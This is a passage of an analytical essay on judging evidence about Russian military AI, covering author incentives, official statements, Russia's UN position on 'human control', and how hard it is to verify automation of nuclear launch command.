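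Authors' interests also distort the record. An institute seeking funding can exaggerate the benefits of its own projects as well as the American threat. A separate budget for AI makes this worse because it rewards people for relabelling ordinary software as AI, a habit Burenok complained about. Candidates for Russian higher degrees also need publications in approved journals, so some may write articles mainly to meet that requirement. These motives don't make any particular claim false, but authors have less to gain from inventing costs, failed trials or unsolved problems than from promising gains. Reports of such difficulties therefore deserve more trust, and Burenok's article does well by this measure.

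Official statements have similar problems. In August 2022, fifteen months after Osyko said that practical application was missing, Yelistratov said AI was "present in all weapons", according to TASS's *Russian defense ministry introducing AI technologies in army* (2022). The ministry can hardly have put AI into every weapon in that time, so he was probably using a very broad definition. In December 2025, Belousov said AI "will improve" decisions by commanders "at all levels", according to TASS's *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention*. Taken literally, that includes the Rocket Forces' central command post, but he was talking about the future and named no system.

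Assurances of human control are even harder to check. Satellite images can show a silo, but not whether the software behind a launch order requires an officer's approval. Even an inspector in the command post would learn little, because the same console could run either kind of program and an update could switch them overnight. Reading the code would help, but Russia would surely refuse to share it, because it would also show an enemy how to attack the system.

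In its submission to the United Nations, the Russian Federation calls human control "an important constraint" on weapons with AI, but insists that each state may choose the form of control and can ensure it "by means other than direct control". The acceptable means it lists include greater reliability, limits on types of target, and testing under real conditions. The document does not mention nuclear forces, but if its definition were applied to them, an official could truthfully promise human control over a system that no operator touches while it runs.

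Outsiders can observe people more easily than software. The almost 6,000 officers on watch need barracks, training courses and a steady supply of cadets, all of which leave public traces. If the Rocket Forces started closing those courses without shrinking their arsenal, that would be a stronger sign of automation than any article. Steady recruitment would be weaker evidence against automation, because officers can keep standing watch long after software has taken over most of the judgement.
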